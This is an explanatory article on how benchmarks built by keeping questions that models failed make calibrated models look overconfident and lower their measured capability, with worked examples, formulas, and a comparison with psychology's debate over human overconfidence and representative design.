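# How adversarially filtered benchmarks distort measured calibration and capability of AI models

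## How are test questions chosen by failure, and why?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. Many benchmark builders collect a large pool of candidate questions, run one or more existing models on them, and keep the ones the models get wrong.

If a model answers 750 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and the builder publishes only the other 250 as a benchmark, the same model scores 0% on it. If the model also gave each answer a 75% probability of being correct, that probability matches its accuracy on the full 1,000 questions but exceeds its accuracy on the 250 by 75 percentage points. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, observe that anyone could do this to any model that makes mistakes, by presenting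 it with a benchmark "entirely consisting of its own test errors".

Real benchmarks are seldom that crude. The models being tested usually differ from the one used for filtering, and builders add human checks. But the published score still depends on which questions were discarded, and leaderboard readers never see those questions.

### Terms and measures

An *item* is one test question or task with its scoring rule, and the *pool* is the full set of candidate items the builder picks from. The *natural distribution* is the mix of tasks, at their real frequencies, that a model or person encounters in a specified setting, such as the questions patients send to a medical chatbot over a month. A pool need not resemble any natural distribution, and filtering usually reduces the resemblance.

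*Adversarial filtering* means keeping test questions because one or more models, called *adversary models*, fail them. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) use the term only for filtering a finished pool of questions, not for writing new questions against a live model. Bowman and Dahl use it for both, which makes sense when the concern is scores, because both methods select questions that a model got wrong.

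Both are cases of *outcome selection*, in which the builder picks items by whether an answer came out right or wrong, not by a feature visible in the question. Tests can also be made harder without outcome selection. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state the probability that the guess fell within 20, 10, 5 or 1 years of the truth. The question states the margin, so a model has grounds for lowering its confidence when the margin is narrow. With a filtered item, the wording gives a model no sign that the item was chosen because an earlier model got it wrong.

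*Confidence* is the probability that a model or person gives that its own answer is correct. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out right. Their formal condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

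The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of questions. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a set of questions together, and "this model is well calibrated" is an incomplete statement unless the set is specified.

For a set of n items, the usual measures are:

- accuracy = number of correct answers / n
- mean confidence = sum of the confidences / n
- *overconfidence* = mean confidence − accuracy
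- expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For the last of these, the researcher sorts the items into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin m, and weights it by the number of items nₘ in the bin. A root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root afterwards. Overconfidence has a sign, and a negative value means underconfidence. *Calibration error*, in either version, has none. Here is a pool of five items:

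| Item | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.9 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.6 | wrong |

Mean confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.12. The two items at 0.9 form a bin with accuracy 0.50 and a gap of 0.40. The three at 0.6 form a bin with accuracy 0.67 and a gap of 0.07. That gives an ECE of (2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.07) / 5, or 0.20, and an RMS error of 0.26. ECE is larger than overconfidence because the model is slightly underconfident in the lower bin, which offsets some of the upper bin's gap in the signed measure but adds to ECE. Filtering the pool by failure leaves only B and E. Accuracy is then 0 and mean confidence is 0.75, so overconfidence and ECE are both 0.75.

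### Why builders discard the easy items

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a better model. Bowman and Dahl describe how this happened to GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks on which models came to approach or exceed human scores. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked other researchers for harder tasks but rejected most of them because BERT, a 2018 language model, already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly, so they were already selecting by failure. By 2021, models had effectively saturated those tasks too.

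Easy items are also inefficient, since an item that every model gets right cannot distinguish between models. Bowman and Dahl compare a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove one error in twenty, but a few thousand items are enough to detect the first, while the second takes about a hundred times as many. A benchmark builder who can find items that models still miss can distinguish between models equally well with a far smaller test.

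The other motive is to remove accidental cues to the answer. In natural language inference, a common task in this literature, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This should be impossible without the premise. But Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, reached 72% on SNLI, the best-known such dataset, after training on the hypotheses alone. Guessing would give about 33%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different wording for different labels, and the model had learned these patterns. High scores on such data are therefore little evidence of inference ability, and removing the items whose wording reveals the label is a reasonable repair.

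Some recent benchmark builders also worry that models will answer from what they absorbed in training. To reduce this risk, *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, drops multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer correctly.

A filter that uses only whether models answered correctly cannot distinguish an item whose wording leaks the answer from one that is easy because models have mastered the skill. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering because it can remove phenomena that are necessary for the task but that the adversary model already handles well. For example, a reading test could lose all the constructions that models understand well, and it would then no longer measure reading in general.

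### AFLite, step by step

The most closely studied filter of this type is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande* to filter a set of pronoun puzzles. The classic puzzle says that a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and asks what "it" is. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Crowd workers had supplied about 53,000 valid questions of this kind, and the team filtered them as follows.

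1. *Embed the items.* The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those. It then ran the other 47,000 through the tuned model and stored an embedding for each, meaning the list of numbers by which the network represents the text.
2. *Train weak classifiers on random splits.* The team drew 10,000 items at random, trained a simple linear classifier (a logistic regression) to predict the answer from the embedding, and applied it to all the items left out. It did this 64 times, with a fresh split each time.
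3. *Score each item's predictability.* The score is the number of correct predictions for the item, from classifiers that had not trained on it, divided by the number of all such predictions. "Correct" here means agreement with the *answer key*, the answer recorded as right. In the first round each item stays out of roughly 50 of the 64 training sets, so a score of 0.75 stands for about 38 correct predictions.
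4. *Remove the most predictable.* Up to 500 items with the highest scores go, provided that they score at least 0.75.
5. *Repeat* on what is left, until fewer than 500 items pass the threshold or fewer than 10,000 items remain.

Removing 500 items a round, AFLite took more than sixty rounds and left 12,282 questions. In one pair of sentences that it flagged, a monkey loved some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can find what "them" refers to by matching the tone of the words, since "exciting" fits with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". A filter based on single words would have missed this cue.

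Le Bras and colleagues later supplied a theory that defines a dataset's *representation bias* as the accuracy that simple classifiers, trained on part of the dataset, can be expected to reach on the rest from the embeddings alone. This equals the average of the items' predictability scores. An ideal filter would search every subset above a minimum size for the one with the lowest bias, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so AFLite removes the most predictable items a slice at a time and rescores the rest each time.

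On SNLI, filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, because RoBERTa still reached 88.3% on the original test after training on a random subset of the same size. The version that read only hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which is good evidence that discarding items removed cues. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. People do not need the cues, so losing them probably does not explain the human drop. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the procedure may also remove items that are genuinely easy.

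AFLite originally filtered training and test data together. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to filter only the test items. In most of the paper's runs, the first round removed more than half of those items. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of adversary.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

AFLite grew out of an earlier method that keeps each question and replaces its wrong answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions, from the captions of consecutive video scenes. A model reads the first caption and the opening of the second ("On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She ...") and picks which of four endings comes next. The right ending is normally the rest of the real second caption. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong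 endings for each question.

The filter then worked on a shortlist of nine wrong endings for each question. In each round, the team trained classifiers on 80% of the questions to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones. In the other 20%, the filter replaced wrong endings that the classifiers identified easily with harder ones, two at a time. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as sentence length, word choice and how probable the text was under a language model. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were plausible. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60%.

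That lasted a few months, until BERT reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for chance, when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the scenes they were meant to continue. Scrambling the words inside each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. The machine-written endings contained traces of their origin that the 2018 classifiers had been too weak to detect.

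So the team rebuilt the dataset with a better text generator, added passages from how-to articles, and used BERT itself as the classifier. People scored 95.6% on the result and BERT scored 47.3%, which was still the best score of any model tested. An older system that had scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3%. The new filter shared a name with SWAG's but worked differently. SWAG's classifiers could respond only to style, which ought not to matter. BERT was the strongest general language model then available, and an ending it rejected might have been clumsy in style or absurd in content.

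Selection also raised the human score. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60% against the machine-filtered endings. Several rounds of replacing the endings that workers found realistic brought this to 94%, and the team then kept the questions on which workers agreed most. The 48-point gap between people and BERT on HellaSwag is real for those items. But the builders selected items that were hard for models and easy for people, so the gap doesn't show how much better people are than BERT at guessing what happens next in general.

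### Writing questions against a live model

The designs described so far filter an existing pool of questions. In model-in-the-loop writing, a person writes each question while testing it against the adversary model, and tries again until the model fails. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a natural language inference test in three rounds. The writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a sentence that fit the label given the passage but that the model would label differently. After every try, the screen showed the model's probability for each label. Writers had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds, and they earned a bonus for each sentence that the model mislabeled and other people then confirmed. Two checkers had to agree with the writer's label, with a third to break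 ties. The test sets contain only sentences that the model mislabeled and whose labels were confirmed this way.

BERT was the adversary in the first round. It agreed with the writers' intended label on about 70% of the sentences they wrote to trick it, but scored 0.0% on the resulting test set. For the later rounds, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The base models for these rounds scored about 20% on their own test sets, where blind guessing gives 33%. Only selection by failure can readily explain scores below chance, though there is some merit in Nie and colleagues' reading of them as evidence of weaknesses that the whole class of models shares.

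Bartolo and colleagues studied how much the failures depend on which model is used as the adversary. Their dataset, which others call AdversarialQA, consists of questions about short passages, each answered by a stretch of the passage. A worker wrote a question and marked the answer, and beat the model if its answer scored 40% or less on a standard measure of word overlap with the worker's. Workers earned two dollars for a batch in which they had to write up to five questions that beat the model. They succeeded in 59% of tries against BiDAF, the oldest and weakest of the three adversaries, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. Questions stayed in the test sets only if at least one of three other people could answer them.

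The team then retrained each adversary on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained copies answered between 11% and 20% of the adversarial questions exactly right, while the originals had answered none. Some of the failures were therefore accidents of one training run, but most were not. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 87% of ordinary questions of this type, while its retrained copies did so for only 16% of the adversarial ones.

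### Hard subsets and the rules now in use

A builder can also test models on a finished benchmark, then publish the hard part separately. The best-known case is BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 subset of BIG-bench, which was a community project with 204 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the subset contains the 23 tasks on which no language model outperformed the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the other conditions, which are mostly practical, including enough examples, a human baseline, and simple scoring. Because the builders selected whole tasks, they kept the easy questions within hard tasks, so this selection is milder than choosing question by question.

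By February 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder, related one and kept revising until two reference models both scored below 70%. They sometimes based revisions on how a model solved the task. Lengthening true-or-false expressions did not make them harder for the reference model, which turned them into a line of Python code, so the team added pieces of text that code cannot evaluate directly.

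HealthBench Hard applies the idea to medical conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 1,000 examples, chosen for difficulty, on which frontier models scored below 32%. The choice of subset can determine what later studies measure. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) evaluates a medical assistant on only these 1,000 examples, on the grounds that they matter for high-stakes use.

Selecting questions by failure is thus common, but the rules vary in strictness. Benchmarks that filter with a single model often require only partial failure. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of executive decision problems, admits a question if Claude Haiku 4.5 meets at most 60% of a checklist, averaged over five attempts. It labels a question "easy" if that average is between 50% and 60%. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions for AI agents, also filters with one model. Its builders compared two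 possible filters and found that the weaker one would have removed about a fifth of the questions that the stronger one kept.

Filtering questions with several models is also common. The parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, starts with questions that users frequently ask, which is close to a natural distribution, and keeps only those that none of five open-weight models answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test from 2025, also screened its questions against several models. *ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture benchmark for models that read images, gives enough detail to redo the opening example with real figures. Its builders ran four models on 2,200 candidate questions and sent the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly to manual review. The four models averaged 36% on those 1,013 questions, while the counts imply an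 average between 57% and 71% on the whole pool.

Some benchmarks select questions by human failure rather than model failure. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, has a "Diamond" subset of questions that specialists answered correctly and most of the skilled non-specialists, whose degrees were in other fields, got wrong.

| Rule | What the builder keeps | Older example | In use in 2025–26 |
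|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | Items that a single adversary model gets wrong, or mostly wrong | Adversarial NLI, first round; AdversarialQA | *EuroExec*; *DRBENCHER* |
| Several models fail | Items that some, most or all of a panel get wrong | SWAG, with a committee of classifiers | *The FACTS Leaderboard* (all of five fail); *ARCH-B* (at least two of four); *HeurekaBench* (at least one of two); HealthBench Hard |
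| Non-experts fail | Items that specialists get right and most other skilled people get wrong | GPQA Diamond | GPQA itself, which *DRBENCHER* takes as a point of comparison |
| People succeed while models fail | Items or tasks on which people outscore every model | HellaSwag; BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which inherits its 23 task areas from BIG-Bench Hard |

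## Why can a calibrated model look overconfident on questions it failed?

Models can look badly overconfident on benchmarks that keep only the questions models failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model evaluated, on questions that leading models had already failed. Some of that error may be real overconfidence, but even a model that was perfectly calibrated on the full pool of questions would look overconfident on the ones it failed. The size of this effect can be calculated.

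### The same answers before and after filtering

Take a pool of 1,000 questions and a model that gives a confidence of 0.9 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. The figures are made up for illustration. The model is calibrated at both levels:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

Accuracy is 75% and mean confidence is 0.75, so overconfidence on the pool is zero. A builder then keeps only the 250 questions the model got wrong. The model had a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of these and 0.6 on the other 200, so its mean confidence is (50 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.6) / 250, or 0.66. Its accuracy on these questions is 0%, so it now looks overconfident by 66 percentage points.

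If a calibrated model answers 500 questions with 0.9 confidence, we expect it to get about 50 wrong. The filter keeps those 50 and removes the 450 it got right, so the model looks overconfident on the remaining questions even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The calculation works for any calibrated model. At confidence c the model fails a share 1 − c of the questions, so each level counts in proportion to 1 − c among the failures:

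mean confidence on the failures = E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c]

Here E stands for the average over the pool, and the example gives 0.165 / 0.25 = 0.66. This is lower than the pool's mean confidence of 0.75 because the model fails more often where it is less confident. Confidence therefore falls by only 9 points on the filtered questions, while accuracy falls by 75.

### Asking the failed questions again

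That 0% describes answers the model has already given. People who use a benchmark collect new answers, so the score also depends on how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose the same model takes the 250 questions again and gives each the same confidence as before. Its expected results under three assumptions are:

| Answers on the retest | Right, out of 250 | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
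|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0 | 0% | 66 points |
| Fixed for half the questions, fresh draws for the other half | about 83 | 33% | 33 points |
| All fresh draws | 165 | 66% | 0 points |

If a model's answers never change, a confidence of 0.9 means that it always gets the same nine-tenths of such questions right and the rest wrong. If its answers are sampled anew each time, it has a 90% chance of getting any such question right on each attempt. On average, it would then get 45 of the 50 questions at 0.9 right and 120 of the 200 at 0.6, for a total of 165 out of 250, or 66%, which matches its mean confidence.

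The recovery in the last row is *regression to the mean*. Cases chosen for an extreme result that was partly luck tend to give a less extreme result the next time, because the luck does not carry over. The model has not improved, though a rise from 0% to 66% could be mistaken for progress. Results on the pool are not enough to tell which row applies, because the model scores 75% with the same confidences in all three.

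Most models will fall somewhere between the extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into two parts. Data variance arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, and prediction variance arises because the model gives different answers to the same question. This split gives a general rule for the retest. Take the questions at one confidence level c, and let p be the model's chance of getting a particular one of them right. For a calibrated model, p averages c. The probability of failing a question and then passing it is p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) is the prediction variance. The total variance is c(1 − c). If prediction variance makes up a share r of the total, then

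accuracy on the retest = r × c(1 − c) / (1 − c) = r × c

Setting r to 0, ½ and 1 gives the three rows of the table. The rule also applies in the more realistic case where each question has its own chance of success.

Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models are compared. This shows that run-to-run variation is large on many benchmarks, but it does not give a value for r, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

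Actual retests give very different values. *CrossProjection* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about buildings, gave each model the same 96 inputs twice. One model, Terra, got 46 right in each round, but ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. On a benchmark made from its 50 first-round failures, Terra would therefore have scored 0% in the first round and 20% in the second. If it had had the same, independent chance of success on every question in each round, the second score would have been about 48%.

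*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports far more stable answers. One model, Luna Decisions, scored 89.08% in each of three runs. On all 1,271 questions where it gave a valid answer in every run, it chose the same option each time, and its probabilities were identical too. On a benchmark made from its own errors, it would score 0% and look equally overconfident every time the test was repeated. Another model, JEV, changed its choice on only 24 of 1,273 questions across the three runs. It failed about 149 questions in the first run, so it could have answered at most about 16% of those correctly in the second.

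The models that Bartolo and colleagues retrained also fall near the stable end, since they still missed most of the questions that the originals had failed. A low score on a retest is good evidence that a model's errors are stable, but it doesn't show whether the model was calibrated on the pool.

### Tests with low scores

Regression to the mean also affects whole tests. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, give an example from psychology in which four sets of questions each have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. Because each set is a limited sample, the observed accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The two sets with low scores show 5 points of overconfidence, and the other two show 5 points of underconfidence. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, even though confidence is unbiased in every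 set.

This happens because researchers use observed accuracy twice, first to measure how difficult a set of questions is and then to calculate overconfidence by subtracting it from confidence. Bad luck on a set therefore makes the set look harder and the people who took it look more overconfident.

In psychology, the hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard question sets together with underconfidence on easy ones. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), proves that even perfect judges, whose confidence on every item equals their true probability of being right, will almost always show it. Their observed accuracy on a test is their mean confidence plus a chance error ε, so their overconfidence is −ε. Merkle then adds random error to the confidence that judges report. The effect remains as long as the variance of that error is below E[t(1 − t)], where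 t is the judge's true probability of being right. With t spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the threshold is 0.167. Experimental estimates of real judges' error variance range from 0.015 to 0.03, which is far too low to remove the effect.

E[t(1 − t)] is also the numerator in the formula for mean confidence on failures, and it was 0.165 in the example. On a test of 100 questions like those in the example, the typical chance error in the score is √(0.165 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. On 1,000 questions it is a little over 1 point. Choosing tests by their scores therefore produces far less spurious overconfidence through luck than choosing questions one at a time, which produced up to 66 points.

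Juslin and colleagues also describe a simple remedy for whole tests, taken from earlier work by Klayman and colleagues. The researcher splits each test in two, using one half to measure its difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence, so bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the second. This doesn't help with a benchmark made only of failed questions, because both halves have gone through the same filter.

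### When some right answers survive

Most filters are less strict than the one in the example, and people mostly use the resulting benchmarks to test other models. The tested model will then get some of the surviving questions right. Let k_r be the probability that the filter keeps a question that the tested model answers correctly, and k_w the probability that it keeps one that the model gets wrong. At confidence c, a share c × k_r of the questions are right and survive, and a share (1 − c) × k_w are wrong and survive. Accuracy among the survivors is therefore

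c·k_r / (c·k_r + (1 − c)·k_w)

Suppose the filter keeps every question the model got wrong and 4% of those it got right, so k_w = 1 and k_r = 0.04. In the pool of 1,000, 68 questions at confidence 0.9 survive, and the model gets 18 of them right, or about 26%. At confidence 0.6, 212 survive and it gets 12 right, or about 6%. Across the benchmark, the model scores 11% with a mean confidence of 0.67.

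The formula is easier to follow in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds at every confidence level by k_r / k_w, which is 1/25 here, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 25, and odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 50. The filtering affects accuracy only through this ratio, so a builder who keeps 2% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones gets the same accuracies from a smaller benchmark.

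Medical statisticians use the same rule when a disease is more common in one hospital than in another. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that a change in how common the outcome is shifts the log odds by the same amount at every predicted probability. The shift does not change the size of any error in the model's own log odds, so if a model is already overconfident on the unfiltered pool, filtering adds to that overconfidence. The filtered scores alone do not show how much of the resulting gap comes from each source.

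Using a single ratio for all confidence levels assumes that the filter selects at random within each outcome (right or wrong). Among the questions a model answers correctly, for example, the filter must be as likely to keep those at 0.9 as those at 0.6. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that this kind of adjustment is exact only under that assumption, and reports that it failed to improve calibration when the assumption did not hold. The assumption is doubtful for a benchmark, because questions that one model answers correctly with high confidence are probably easy for the adversary model as well, so fewer of them will survive. If the filter kept only 2% of the right answers at 0.9, accuracy there would be 15% instead of 26%. The formula still holds at each level if k_r and k_w are set separately for that level, and one could then also invert it to recover accuracy on the pool.

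### A limit on what selection can explain

Selection can make a calibrated model look very overconfident, but it can explain only a limited amount of confidence. Suppose a filter keeps a share q of the question pool, all of them questions the model failed. If the model is calibrated on the pool, its mean confidence on the kept questions is at most 1 − q.

To prove this, write s(c) for the share of questions at confidence c that the filter keeps.

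1. A calibrated model fails a share 1 − c of the questions at confidence c, and the filter keeps nothing but failures. So s(c) ≤ 1 − c, which is the same as c ≤ 1 − s(c).
2. The average of s(c) over the pool is q. Each confidence level counts among the survivors in proportion to s(c), so mean confidence on the survivors is E[c·s(c)] / q.
3. Putting the larger quantity 1 − s(c) in place of c shows that this mean is at most E[s(c)(1 − s(c))] / q, which equals 1 − E[s(c)²] / q.
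4. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so E[s(c)²] ≥ q². The mean is therefore at most 1 − q²/q, or 1 − q.

In the running example, a quarter of the pool survives the filter, so the limit is 0.75. The actual figure is 0.66. A model reaches the limit if it gives every question the same confidence and the filter keeps every failure.

The limit still holds if people later review the questions, provided they only remove some. If reviewers happened to keep only the 50 failures on which the model was most confident, each at 0.9, mean confidence would rise to 0.9. But the surviving share would drop to 5%, which would raise the limit to 0.95.

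Mean confidence above 1 − q is therefore evidence that the model was overconfident on the pool, though chance could also explain it in a small benchmark. An overconfident model can also fall below this limit, so a lower mean confidence is not evidence of calibration. The test is most useful when the filter is lenient. If half the pool survives, the limit is 0.5, so a mean confidence of 0.6 is too high for a calibrated model. If 1% survives, the limit is 0.99, and hardly any model would exceed it.

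A model other than the adversary answers some of the surviving questions correctly, so the proof applies only to those it got wrong, with q as their share of the pool. Whichever model is tested, using the limit on a real benchmark requires knowing how many candidate questions the builder discarded.

### Selecting by what the question shows

A builder could also make a test harder without looking at anyone's answers, for example by keeping only long questions. Suppose the long questions are the 500 in the pool on which the model's confidence was 0.6. Its accuracy on them is 60%, down from 75% on the full pool, but this matches its confidence, so it remains calibrated.

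Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, compare the two kinds of selection in a simulation. They generated 10,000 patients with two visible features and gave the model the exact formula for each patient's risk, so it was calibrated by construction. They then hid some of the patients' outcomes in different ways:

| Patients kept | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration |
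|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly those with predicted risks near 50% | 0.63 | 0.68 | Still correct |
| All those without the outcome, half of those with it | 0.75 | 0.84 | Risks look too high |

AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Selecting hard cases by their features lowered accuracy and AUROC but left calibration intact, while selecting by outcome worsened only calibration. Accuracy in the table refers to yes-or-no predictions, and it stayed the same under selection by outcome only because the model was equally good at recognising patients with and without the outcome.

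For benchmarks, "the answer is right" takes the place of "the patient has the outcome". A filter that keeps failures corresponds to the last row, with k_r = 0.5 and k_w = 1. By the selection formula, predictions of 0.7 should come true 54% of the time after this filter.

This difference arises because calibration depends on how outcomes are distributed given the features, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. If a builder selects questions by visible features alone, the model still answers questions with particular features correctly as often as it did in the original pool, and only the number of such questions changes. Selecting by outcome changes how often the model answers them correctly.

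In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proves a more general result about a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. An assessor may choose the test days by any rule that uses only what is known by the day before. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain that, over an endless series of such days, the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency of rain will shrink to zero. Dawid notes that this can fail if the choice depends on whether it rained, because the assessor could then pick only dry days. The theorem describes what the forecaster must expect, so it does not show that any real forecaster is calibrated.

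This protection against visible selection holds only if the model's confidence already reflects all the relevant information in the question. Suppose a second model also gets 90% of the short questions and 60% of the long ones right, but gives all 1,000 a confidence of 0.75. It is calibrated on the whole pool but overconfident by 15 points on the long questions. That overconfidence is real, because the model could have used question length to set its confidence. Similarly, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated over all days, but if wet days come in runs, the forecast will be too low on days that follow rain.

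Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define multicalibration, a property between these two cases. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of computations, such as small decision trees, can identify from the available data. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover groups that can be identified only from the outcomes. In their example, an algorithm forecasts the weather a year ahead for ten winter days, giving each day a 0.8 probability of rain in city A and 0.2 in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast was unfair to the city's two sunny days, which were just as sunny as those in B, but nothing distinguished those two days beforehand. The same complaint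 can be made about a calibrated model tested on a benchmark made of its failures, because those questions were also selected by outcome.

On real benchmarks, it can be hard to tell whether overconfidence is a fault in the model or a result of the filtering. The filter selects questions using a model's answers, but the questions it keeps may also look different from the ones it discards, especially if people wrote them to trick a model. If a model could detect a trick question from its wording, it should lower its confidence, and failing to do so is a real fault. If the remaining questions look just like the discarded ones, no model would have had a basis for being less confident on them. One way to check is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their text, but this requires the discarded questions.

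Results on adversarial questions alone are ambiguous. For example, *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) reports that a model answering questions about images was systematically overconfident on adversarial samples, but not on samples from an unfamiliar distribution. A model that was calibrated on the full pool of questions would show this pattern if the adversarial ones were selected because it failed them. A model that overlooked visible signs of a trick would also show it.

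## Did human overconfidence vanish when questions were sampled at random?

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Experiments in the 1970s suggested that people were overconfident about their general knowledge, but critics replied in the 1990s that the experimenters had picked misleading questions. When researchers drew two-choice questions at random, most of the overconfidence disappeared. Some remained on hard questions, and people asked to give a range for an unknown number were still much too confident in their ranges.

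### Sampling situations as well as people

The critics built on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. His rule of *representative design* is that experimenters should sample their test items from the environment to which they want to generalise. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his complaint that psychologists applied a "double standard": they sampled people carefully but generalised from a few situations they had designed themselves.

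Brunswik thought the choice of situations mattered because people judge the world by *cues*, signs that usually but not always indicate what they want to know. A judge who sets bail cannot see whether a defendant will abscond, but can see whether the defendant has a permanent home. People learn from experience how reliable such cues are and which ones tend to occur together. If an experiment presents every combination of cue values equally often, it breaks up those patterns and may only show how people handle cases they never meet.

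A 1975 study that Dhami and colleagues review shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Eighteen San Diego judges set bail for invented defendants whose four characteristics varied independently, and three of the characteristics affected the amount. When the researchers watched five of the same judges set bail in 105 real cases, only one characteristic affected it. Similar comparisons in other fields gave mixed results.

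In 1944 Brunswik applied his rule to judgements of size. For four weeks an experimenter followed a student through her day, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. These 180 stops let Brunswik generalise to the things she ordinarily saw, which he could not have done with objects prepared in a laboratory. He conceded that he had not precisely defined the population he was sampling, and which environment a test should sample is a separate question.

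### The almanac questions

Research on confidence did not follow Brunswik's rule. In the standard experiment, people answered two-choice, almanac-style factual questions. After each answer, they stated how likely it was to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. For example, a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone (Moore and Healy, 2008, *The Trouble With Overconfidence*). According to Dhami and colleagues, people in such studies are typically right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 75% when they say 90%.

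Also in 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence changed to underconfidence as accuracy rose above about 75%. Later studies repeatedly found the same effect. Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions did little to reduce overconfidence, and many psychologists came to see it as a general flaw in human judgement.

One popular explanation for overconfidence was that people who have chosen an answer search their memory for reasons it is right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in 1980 by asking people to write down a reason against their answer before they rated their confidence. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) reports that this lowered overconfidence by only 2 percentage points, and that a 1982 repeat of the experiment found no effect.

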